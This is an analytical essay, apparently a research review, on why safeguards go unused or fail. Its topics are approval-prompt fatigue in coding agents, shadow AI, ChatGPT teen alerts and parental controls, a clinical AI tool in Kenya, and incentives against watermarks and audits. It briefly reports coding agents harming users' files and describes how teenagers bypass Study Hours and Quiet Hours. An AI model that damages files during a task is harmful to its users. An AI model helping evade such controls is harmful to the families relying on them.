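Approval prompts are well suited to produce habituation, the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user would have to read for nearly three hours to catch one dangerous command, and almost all of that time would seem wasted. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

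In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same loss of attention among users of Cursor, a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's. Both companies were introducing automated alternatives and so had a reason to emphasise the problem, but the interviews support their accounts.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation within a session cannot explain most of the failures. They may already have had the habit when they started. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research on similar screens, which found that few people read or understood the permissions a phone app requested during installation, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs without thinking when these resembled familiar boilerplate. Someone who has dismissed thousands of such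 boxes is likely to treat a new one the same way. The research also found that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so better design may help.

People try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to deal with hundreds of prompts, but it works only if users notice the risky ones at a glance. Most of Anthropic's testers missed a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous.

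Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a request, because a prompt usually shows a command rather than its consequences. A routine-looking command to run a setup script, for example, can trigger anything in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and 31 involved a prompt that did not explain what the command would do. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Clearer prompts could help users who review commands, but not those who never see the prompts because they have turned on automatic approval.

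### The effort that security demands

Security researchers noticed this behaviour long before there were AI agents. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. They found that the rules often demanded more than people could reasonably do, although security departments tended to regard staff as careless.

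Many employees had several passwords and had to change them regularly. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, and half also used linked passwords, such as a name followed by a different number each time. A rule meant to limit the damage from a stolen password therefore led to passwords that were easier to guess or find. At one company, people who worked as a team had to use individual passwords, which did not fit the way they worked, so some shared them.

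Adams and Sasse argue that people who have to work around one security measure think less of the rest, and some come to see all password rules as pointless. But most users were willing to take precautions when they could see a reason. At the second company, where security was weak and the threats were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) generalised this idea in *The Compliance Budget* after interviewing 17 employees of two large organisations. People weigh the burden of following a security rule against the benefits, and they comply less once they reach the limit of the effort they can give. Managers should therefore reserve that effort for the rules that matter most. A later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, *Comply or die is dead*, also found that people broke security rules that they thought conflicted with productive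 work.

A measure designed to reduce effort can end up increasing it. Stajano (2026) recalls Pico, a system meant to free people from passwords. It worked with only some accounts, so the people who tried it had to manage Pico and still remember passwords for the rest. They rejected it, which Stajano considers a pragmatic decision.

An approval prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but a coding session can contain hundreds. The budget idea explains why someone might read the first few, skim the next 20 and then turn them off. It also fits what programmers told Salerno and colleagues about deadlines. One who had three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing and only testing whether the result worked. The software's options can make matters worse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between a stream of prompts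 and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

These interview studies explain people's reasons well, but they can't show where the limit lies or how much attention people would regain if they saw fewer prompts. Yan's experiment suggests that showing fewer prompts may not be enough. A second group in that experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

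Most of the failures came from people's own approvals. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to them, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. A second group, who had to approve every action, approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. This counts against the simple idea that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining prompts more closely. But it is an imperfect test of the compliance budget, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment.

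### Does feeling protected make people careless?

People who had just written their own safety rules may have felt protected and become less careful. Yan did not test this explanation, but it resembles the theory of risk compensation, which holds that people take more risks when they feel safer and so lose some or all of the benefit of a safety measure. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, arguing that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving more dangerously, which had cancelled out the lives saved.

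Later evidence mostly contradicts this strong version. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen found no support for the theory, and two supported it.

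A weaker version of this claim is easier to believe. Some families in the Orissa trial stopped boiling their water once they had tablets because the tablets seemed to make boiling unnecessary, not because they were seeking danger. The switch harmed them only if the tablets worked less well than boiling.

Users of coding agents make similar substitutions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% when other safeguards limited risky actions. Some interviewees also paid less attention to prompts in such environments. This is reasonable if the isolation contains the damage, but it becomes a problem when users overestimate the protection. For example, they may leave an agent unattended with access to important data because they think an automated check will catch everything.

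There is little direct evidence of how much safeguards make AI users less careful, but the effect seems unlikely to cancel out the whole benefit of a good safeguard. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, for instance, serious unintended harm was less common with the automated check than with manual approval. The risk is greater when a safeguard catches very little, because even a small loss of care could outweigh the harm it prevents. Approval prompts may carry this risk if users assume they would notice a dangerous command.

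### Unapproved AI tools at work

Employees can also avoid a safeguard by using a different product. Many companies provide an approved AI system that logs its use and controls what data may leave the company. Staff avoid those controls when they use a personal chatbot account instead, a practice commonly called shadow AI.

Estimates of how many workers use AI tools without approval vary widely. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations, reported in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) puts the share who use unapproved tools every month at half. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using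 banned tools.

The survey figures vary partly because their questions differ. A tool can be outside the IT department's control without being banned, and an employee may not know which tools the company has approved. Fortune (2025) reports that research by MIT's Project NANDA found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. A company with one such employee would count towards the 90%, so the figure does not mean that most workers do this. Some of the surveys also come from companies that sell security or IT products and benefit from concern about the problem. Together, the surveys support the conclusion that the practice is common, but not any particular percentage.

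Employees give reasons much like those Adams and Sasse heard. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% of those surveyed were willing to accept security risks from unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if there was no approved option.

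Providing approved AI tools does not always stop employees from using unapproved ones. In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Three quarters of the people who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them, most often employee or customer data and internal documents. More than half (57%) said their direct managers knew they were using such tools.

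## Why do optional protections go unused?

Many protections for AI users are optional, so someone has to learn that they exist, turn them on and keep them on. Leaving a protection off takes no effort, unlike working around one, and a family without it may never have decided against it. People drop out at several of these steps, and a count of users does not show which.

### A chain of steps

ChatGPT can alert a parent when a teenager's conversations suggest a danger such as suicide or self-harm, but only if the two have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, either one can send the invitation to link, and the other has to accept it. If the teenager later unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, according to notes by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, on a meeting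 at which OpenAI described the feature.

For an alert to help a teenager in a crisis, six things have to happen:

1. The parent has an account.
2. The parent links it to the teenager's account.
3. The teenager stays logged in to that account and doesn't use another one.
4. The system recognises the risk.
5. The alert reaches the parent in time.
6. The parent does something that helps.

Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. Of 100 teenagers in a crisis, 80 have a parent with an account, and 64 have one whose account is linked. After all six steps, 26 get help (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). For 80 to get help, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

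One weak step can matter more than all the others. If only 10% of parents with an account link it and the other five steps each still succeed 80% of the time, about 3.3 teenagers in 100 get help. Perfect recognition of risk would raise this to 4.1, while doubling the share of parents who link would raise it to 6.6.

Average usage rates can also be misleading, because the families who most need a protection may be the least likely to set it up. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, parents who reported more screen time for their children were less likely to have installed parental controls (*Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds*). This difference may be partly because the controls reduce screen time.

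### Testing the alerts

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, settings and filters that it applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American group that rates media and technology for families, called the product an "unacceptable risk". The group's testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand which of the mental health prompts should lead ChatGPT to suggest a source of help, such as a hotline or a doctor.

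After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. The psychiatrists had judged that 251 of them called for a source of help. The parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within the hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation. The parent account received no more alerts as the testers continued with the same topics.

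The system did not necessarily miss 249 cases, because the prompts covered many conditions, including some for which OpenAI has not promised alerts, and one alert may be enough to warn a parent about several messages. Alert delivery had also improved. In a similar test before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that a test in November 2025 had found delays of at least 24 hours.

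A second test produced no alerts. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and played four teenagers with explicit problems: one suicidal, one cutting herself, one starving herself and one making herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert when first disclosing a problem.

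OpenAI disputes the result, and told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, but added this to its help pages only after reviewing the draft. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and others had not. It stands by its interpretation but does not say how many accounts were in each group.

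If 12 accounts had been linked for long enough, the absence of alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 22%. If only four had, the true rate could be as high as 53%. A three-hour wait makes little difference to a family that keeps its accounts linked for months, so the test may be weak evidence about ordinary use. But the wait cannot explain why accounts that had been linked for longer produced no alerts. The evidence suggests that alerts can miss an explicit first disclosure, but it does not show how often this happens.

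Teenagers whose accounts are not linked get no parental alerts, however well the system recognises a crisis. They still get ChatGPT's replies, which Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers often considered sound. But the replies included a source of help for only 74% of the prompts that called for one, down from 77% before the launch, and named a hotline for 23%, down from 33%. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so these differences may not be due to the new teen settings. OpenAI told Axios that hotline information appeared more often for under-18s in its own larger-scale data from the same period (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*).

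Other parental controls were easy to get around. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. A teenager can leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Fried reports that OpenAI allows this on purpose, after consulting education experts and teenagers. Quiet Hours, which block the app for a set period, were harder to get around, but a teenager could still do so by changing the device's time zone.

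Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, although its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* asserts full editorial independence. The organization also campaigns for stronger protection of children. Neither fact settles the dispute about the three hours. OpenAI could help resolve it by publishing data on real alerts.

Tests with simulated accounts can show whether a product recognises a risk and sends an alert, but not how many families use it. The testers created and linked the accounts themselves and used them as planned, so every test began with the first three steps already complete.

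### How many families use parental controls?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of teenagers' ChatGPT accounts that are linked to a parent's. OpenAI reported "good engagement from families" at the meeting that Better Internet for Kids describes, apparently without giving a number. The best available figures are for social media, where lawsuits and politicians have forced some companies to disclose them.

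The Hill reports figures that Snapchat's chief executive gave the US Senate for Family Center, the app's tool for parents. For Instagram, Social Media Today repeats an estimate that people familiar with the matter gave the Washington Post. *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (eNCA, 2026) reports that lawyers for several US states obtained internal figures for two other Instagram tools and showed them in court in August 2026. Teenagers could turn on both tools themselves: Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. There are also surveys on parental controls for whole devices, including one by FOSI (2026) of about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children in the United States and Australia.

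| Tool | Use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat Family Center | 400,000 of 60 million daily users under 18 (0.7%) | Company's answer to the Senate, The Hill |
| Instagram parental supervision | Under 10% of teenagers at the end of 2022 | Unnamed insiders, Social Media Today |
| Instagram Take a Break, when optional | 1.8% | Internal documents, eNCA |
| Instagram Quiet Mode, when optional | 8.7% | Internal documents, eNCA |
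| Any parental controls on a smartphone | 49% of families with access to one in 2026 | Survey, FOSI |
| ChatGPT account links | Apparently unpublished | None |

The survey figure is far higher than the others, partly because it covers a whole phone, and a parent who has restricted the phone may see no need to set up each app. Parents may also exaggerate, as the Bolivian families did about solar disinfection. Some of the company figures are several years old, and they include countries where a tool may be little known. The company figures are still the better guide to ChatGPT's alerts, because those alerts also require a parent to set up a link inside one app.

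A company can make low use look high by choosing whom to count. In 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on. This was true, but it left out teenagers who had never set one. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram's owner, Meta, testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned the tool on and then took the break (The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*). Meta's lawyer replied that the percentage still represented hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed.

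Meta has since turned both tools on by default for teenagers. Mosseri told the court that use of one had improved significantly, but he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on.

### A warning tool for clinicians in Kenya

Professionals also leave useful tools unused. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult in February 2024. The tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warn of possible errors. Penda's reviewers examined 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses as better than neutral and found none unsafe. But clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. They also often ignored correct advice.

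*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the tool to check the notes automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the tool found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision.

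Much of the work went into making the warnings tolerable. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often because the tool expected a more complete medical history than these clinics usually record, so Penda relaxed the standard. Dismissing one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, a fault that engineers later fixed. Penda considered checking notes only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. It also prioritized speed, even though slower reasoning models did better on difficult questions, because clinicians would not use advice that came too late.

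Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors rated the notes from some of these visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

The difference grew after the initial period ended and Penda began coaching staff and encouraging them to use the tool. The share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some errors, or at least to write notes that did not trigger red alerts. Penda was still adjusting the software during the initial period, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which made the underlying model,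 helped write the study.

Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested the tool's effect on patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, the comparison was also adjusted for clinic and clinician. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% fall to an 8% rise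 (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

The trial therefore found no reliable benefit to patients, but could not rule out a useful one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public (2026) that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a benefit. However, the odds that a reviewer judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the ratio for treatment plans was almost the same.

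Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The tool ran automatically, so clinicians did not have to ask for advice, but many still did not act on it. In the chain of steps for parental alerts, this would be a failure at the last step.

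### Which causes does the evidence support?

Many parents don't know that they might need a protection. A parent who doesn't know that a child uses ChatGPT, for example, has no reason to look for its controls. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and about three in ten parents were unsure. About four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

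Companies do not always try to inform parents. In *Testimony*, Norring (2026) submitted internal company documents to a US Senate committee. According to one, the main purpose of Snapchat's Family Center was to have something to show regulators, interested parents and the press, rather than to "broadly tell everyone to adopt this". Norring, whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill through Snapchat, campaigns against such companies and chose the documents to support that campaign. But the very low use of Family Center is consistent with the stated purpose.

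Information alone may not be enough, however, as the low use of free water treatments in Dhaka suggests.

The evidence that effort keeps people from using protections is also strong, although effort is hard to separate from not knowing. Volichenko testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app. A parent who never finds a setting may have been unaware of it or may have given up looking. Clinicians at Penda knew about the tool but left the first version unused in about 40% of visits, so even one click seems to have been an obstacle.

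Even when each control is quick to set up, managing many of them takes effort. Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a British report, finds that people can now activate safety tools faster than in 2023. But there are also many more tools, with inconsistent names and settings, and some parents remain frustrated. A family may have to learn a different system for each app its children use.

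Parents may lose confidence in optional protections, or never see the point of them, because the benefit is not visible. A parent who receives no alerts cannot tell whether their teenager is safe or the alerts do not work. Parent Zone did find that some parents were sceptical, and in FOSI's survey only 27% of parents thought technology companies were effective at protecting their children from harmful content. Yet among families that used parental controls, between 81% and 86% of parents and children said they worked. These higher figures come from people who had chosen the controls or lived with them, so they do not show why other families did not use them.

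Some families may have good reasons not to use optional protections. In the same survey, 68% of families with access to a smartphone had household rules about it, more than had technical controls. Some teenagers would also refuse to be linked to a parent because they fear how the parent would react. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting such a parent could make the teenager's situation worse.

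False alarms are a serious problem for safeguards that interrupt people often. Penda found that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when the threshold for triggering them is too low. But false alarms cannot be the main reason clinicians disregarded the red alerts in the randomised trial, because the experts considered most of the advice sound. Clinicians may have lacked the time, medicines or confidence to change course, but the trial did not establish which.

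There is no comparable evidence that false alarms lead parents to abandon ChatGPT's alerts, which seem to be rare. A developer might make them rare to prevent this. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and a detector catches 90% of crises but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would send 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Raising the detector's threshold would prevent most of the false alerts, but the detector would then miss more teenagers in danger.

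**Loss of interest** is the least supported of the five causes for digital protections. More than 90% of the teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on, although a user could keep the reminders and still snooze each one. At Penda, the tool's effect grew during the study. Neither case is much evidence about parents, who might link an account after a worrying news story and stop reading the notifications a year later. Companies could check how long accounts stay linked and how often parents open an alert, but the published figures on parental controls cover only how many families have turned them on.

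## Who has an incentive not to adopt a safeguard?

Parents can turn on a safety alert only if a company has built one. The companies and institutions that decide whether a safeguard exists bear the expense, delay or loss of usefulness it causes, while much of the benefit often goes to other people. Suppose a filter would cost an AI company $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm a year, mostly to people who aren't its customers. If lawsuits and lost business make the company bear 10% of that harm, the filter saves it only $1 million. The company would therefore lose $1 million a year by installing the filter, even though society as a whole would gain $8 million. If the company had to bear 30% of the harm, the filter would save it $3 million, more than the filter costs.

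Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. They have studied the problem in water treatment by changing the price and counting the buyers.

### What will households pay for clean water?

In a Kenyan experiment, researchers offered chlorine solution to 854 people in 107 villages at randomly chosen prices. According to *Marketing Household Water Treatment* (2014), only 35% of those offered the market price bought it, compared with 67% of those offered a 50% discount. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that chlorine purchases in Zambia fell from 76% to 43% as the price rose, and that take-up of deworming tablets in Kenya fell from 75% to 18% when a programme began charging an average of 30 US cents per child.

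A family that treats its water also protects its neighbours, who pay nothing towards the cost. This is a good argument for subsidies, but it can't explain why so many households leave free chlorine unused. They are more likely put off by the inconvenience and by the taste, which may have deterred families in Boisson and colleagues' trial.

A much larger experiment measured how much households value clean water when they don't have to treat it themselves. For *The Value of Clean Water*, Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan (2026) worked with a company that treats water locally and delivers it to homes in sealed containers. The trial covered about 60,000 households in 120 villages in Odisha, India. Some households could buy the water at discounts of 10%, 50% or 90%, and others could have it free.

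More than 90% of households ordered water when it was free, and about 89% did so at the lowest price, 0.14 rupees a litre. Demand lasted throughout the experiment but was substantially lower at higher prices. Only 3.6% of households in the control group said they treated their water with chlorine, although local shops sold it cheaply. On average, households were willing to pay about $20 a year for the delivered water. Burlig and colleagues estimate that this is about 14 times what households in the Zambian study would pay for enough chlorine to treat the same amount.

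The trial also offered some households cash for each bottle of free water they did not order. By this measure, the average household would have wanted at least $60 a year to give up the water, which is more than the water cost to supply. Low sales of a safety measure therefore don't show that people place little value on safety, since they may dislike something else that comes with the measure.

Even so, the market would not have supplied most of these families, because few households would buy at prices high enough for the company to make a profit. Burlig and colleagues estimate that free delivery costs $71 to $226 per year of healthy life gained, which would justify public funding. They use Kremer and colleagues' estimate of the fall in child deaths, so the cost would be roughly three times as high if GiveWell's lower estimate is right.

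Charging for a product can also direct it to people who will keep using it. In a Ghanaian trial of water filters, *Eliciting and utilizing willingness-to-pay* (2019) found that use had fallen after a year, particularly among households that had been willing to pay least. But a price excludes people who would use the product and can't afford it, and in the Indian trial almost every household kept ordering the free water.

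### When it is rational to ignore safety advice

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that computer users often have good economic reasons to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but only a small share of them would otherwise have become victims. Herley calculated that if American internet users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from such fraud.

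Suppose, for example, that one user in 250 falls victim to a fraud each year and spends ten hours putting it right. The average loss is 2.4 minutes per user per year. A one-minute daily check takes about six hours a year, about 150 times the loss it could prevent, even if it works perfectly.

Experts who write safety advice do not have to make the effort they ask of users, so they have little reason to keep the advice short. A company also has little reason to limit the warnings on its product, since it does not have to follow them and can point to them if something goes wrong.

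Herley's conclusion depends on the harm being small and falling mainly on the person who ignores the advice. Someone whose hijacked computer sends fraudulent messages to strangers does not count the strangers' losses when deciding whether to follow the advice. Herley also valued users' time at twice the minimum wage, which may be too much for a minute here and there. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, where preventing one could outweigh a great deal of wasted time. The argument is still a useful check on any safeguard that takes up the time of millions of people.

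### What does a safeguard cost an AI company?

The extra computing a safeguard needs is the easiest burden to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that two filters against dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model. A company that serves millions of people would notice such an increase, though Anthropic later redesigned the filters to use much less. Some safeguards cost very little to run, such as Anthropic's watermark for text, which adds no extra words or hidden characters.

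There is only indirect evidence that AI companies lose customers when safety checks delay answers. Penda Health chose a faster model for its clinicians, which suggests that speed matters to some users. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how many customers a company loses because of these delays.

Companies also worry that false alarms will drive users to a less strict competitor. Anthropic's filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 380,000 more refusals, most of them probably unjustified. The worry is plausible, since refused users can open another chatbot in seconds, but it rests more on reasoning than on data about users who switched.

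There is better evidence about watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-made content. To watermark text, a model chooses among words that would fit, slightly favouring some that a secret key picks out, and a detector with the same key can count how often they appear. OpenAI built such a watermark but decided not to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by the company said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

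OpenAI gave other reasons in public. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the company was concerned that people could remove the watermark, that it would burden non-native speakers who rely on AI for help with writing, and that even a low rate of false alarms would affect many people. The last concern is serious, because a detector that wrongly flags one text in 1,000 would flag 10,000 essays if schools ran it on ten million written by humans. A company can have both good and self-interested reasons for leaving out a safeguard, and outsiders can't easily tell which led to the decision.

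Anthropic faced customer objections in August 2026 after disclosing that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, with no way for users to turn this off. Nemecek and colleagues report that thousands of people objected online within days, mainly on the grounds that the watermark would make computer code worse. The business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

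The objections seem to have been exaggerated. Nemecek and colleagues tested the published method that Anthropic's watermark is based on, using two models that anyone can download. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than the random variation between two answers. For code, it lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Claude's watermark may behave differently, and outsiders cannot compare its text with and without the mark. The episode shows that adopting a safeguard can anger customers, but the reports of cancellations give no total, so the lost revenue is unknown.

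### The risk of finding out

A company that tests its product for harm creates a record of what it finds. If it finds a problem and does not fix it, a court may later treat the record as proof that the company knew. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to test, and New York's experience with hiring software provides some evidence that the incentive affects employers' behavior.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that US law prohibits generating sexual images of children, even to test whether an AI model can produce them. Developers report either testing harmless stand-ins or avoiding such tests entirely. The police have the authority to run the tests but may lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues consider the restrictions ethical and necessary, and propose that governments let a few vetted institutions test models under secure conditions.

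### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The audits compare how often a tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but not proof. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

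*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for these documents a few months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 students to look through employers' websites as a determined job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

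Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures don't show that the other employers broke it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

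Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. A published audit could help a rejected candidate or a federal agency sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. This difference may arise because employers with good results are more likely to publish, although the data can't rule out other explanations, such as measurement errors.

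Published audits remained rare. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 after hundreds of hours of searching. These audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so 2% is not a compliance rate. Many of the audits were also weak. They often lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools with acceptable published ratios could have failed the 0.8 test if the missing applicants had been counted.

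In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the city had received very few complaints.

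Weak enforcement reduces an employer's incentive to comply. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of having to pay that is 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500 a year, which could easily be less than the cost of an audit and the legal risk of publishing it. The city has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the chance of a fine may rise. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to consider having their audits checked in a "privileged review", which lawyers can generally keep confidential. That may help employers correct their audits, but the public would not learn what the review found.

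### Labels on AI-made content

Labels on AI-made images and videos depend on at least three parties. The company that makes the generator can add a hidden mark, either a watermark in the image or a note in the metadata stored with the file. The person who posts the image can disclose how they made it. The social media platform can check for marks and show viewers a label.

AI providers, people who post images, and platforms all have reasons not to mark images as AI-generated. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that providers often want to offer customers images that show no sign of being AI-generated. People who post the images may lose attention, since studies have found that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. Platforms risk disputes with users whose real photographs they mislabel as AI-generated.

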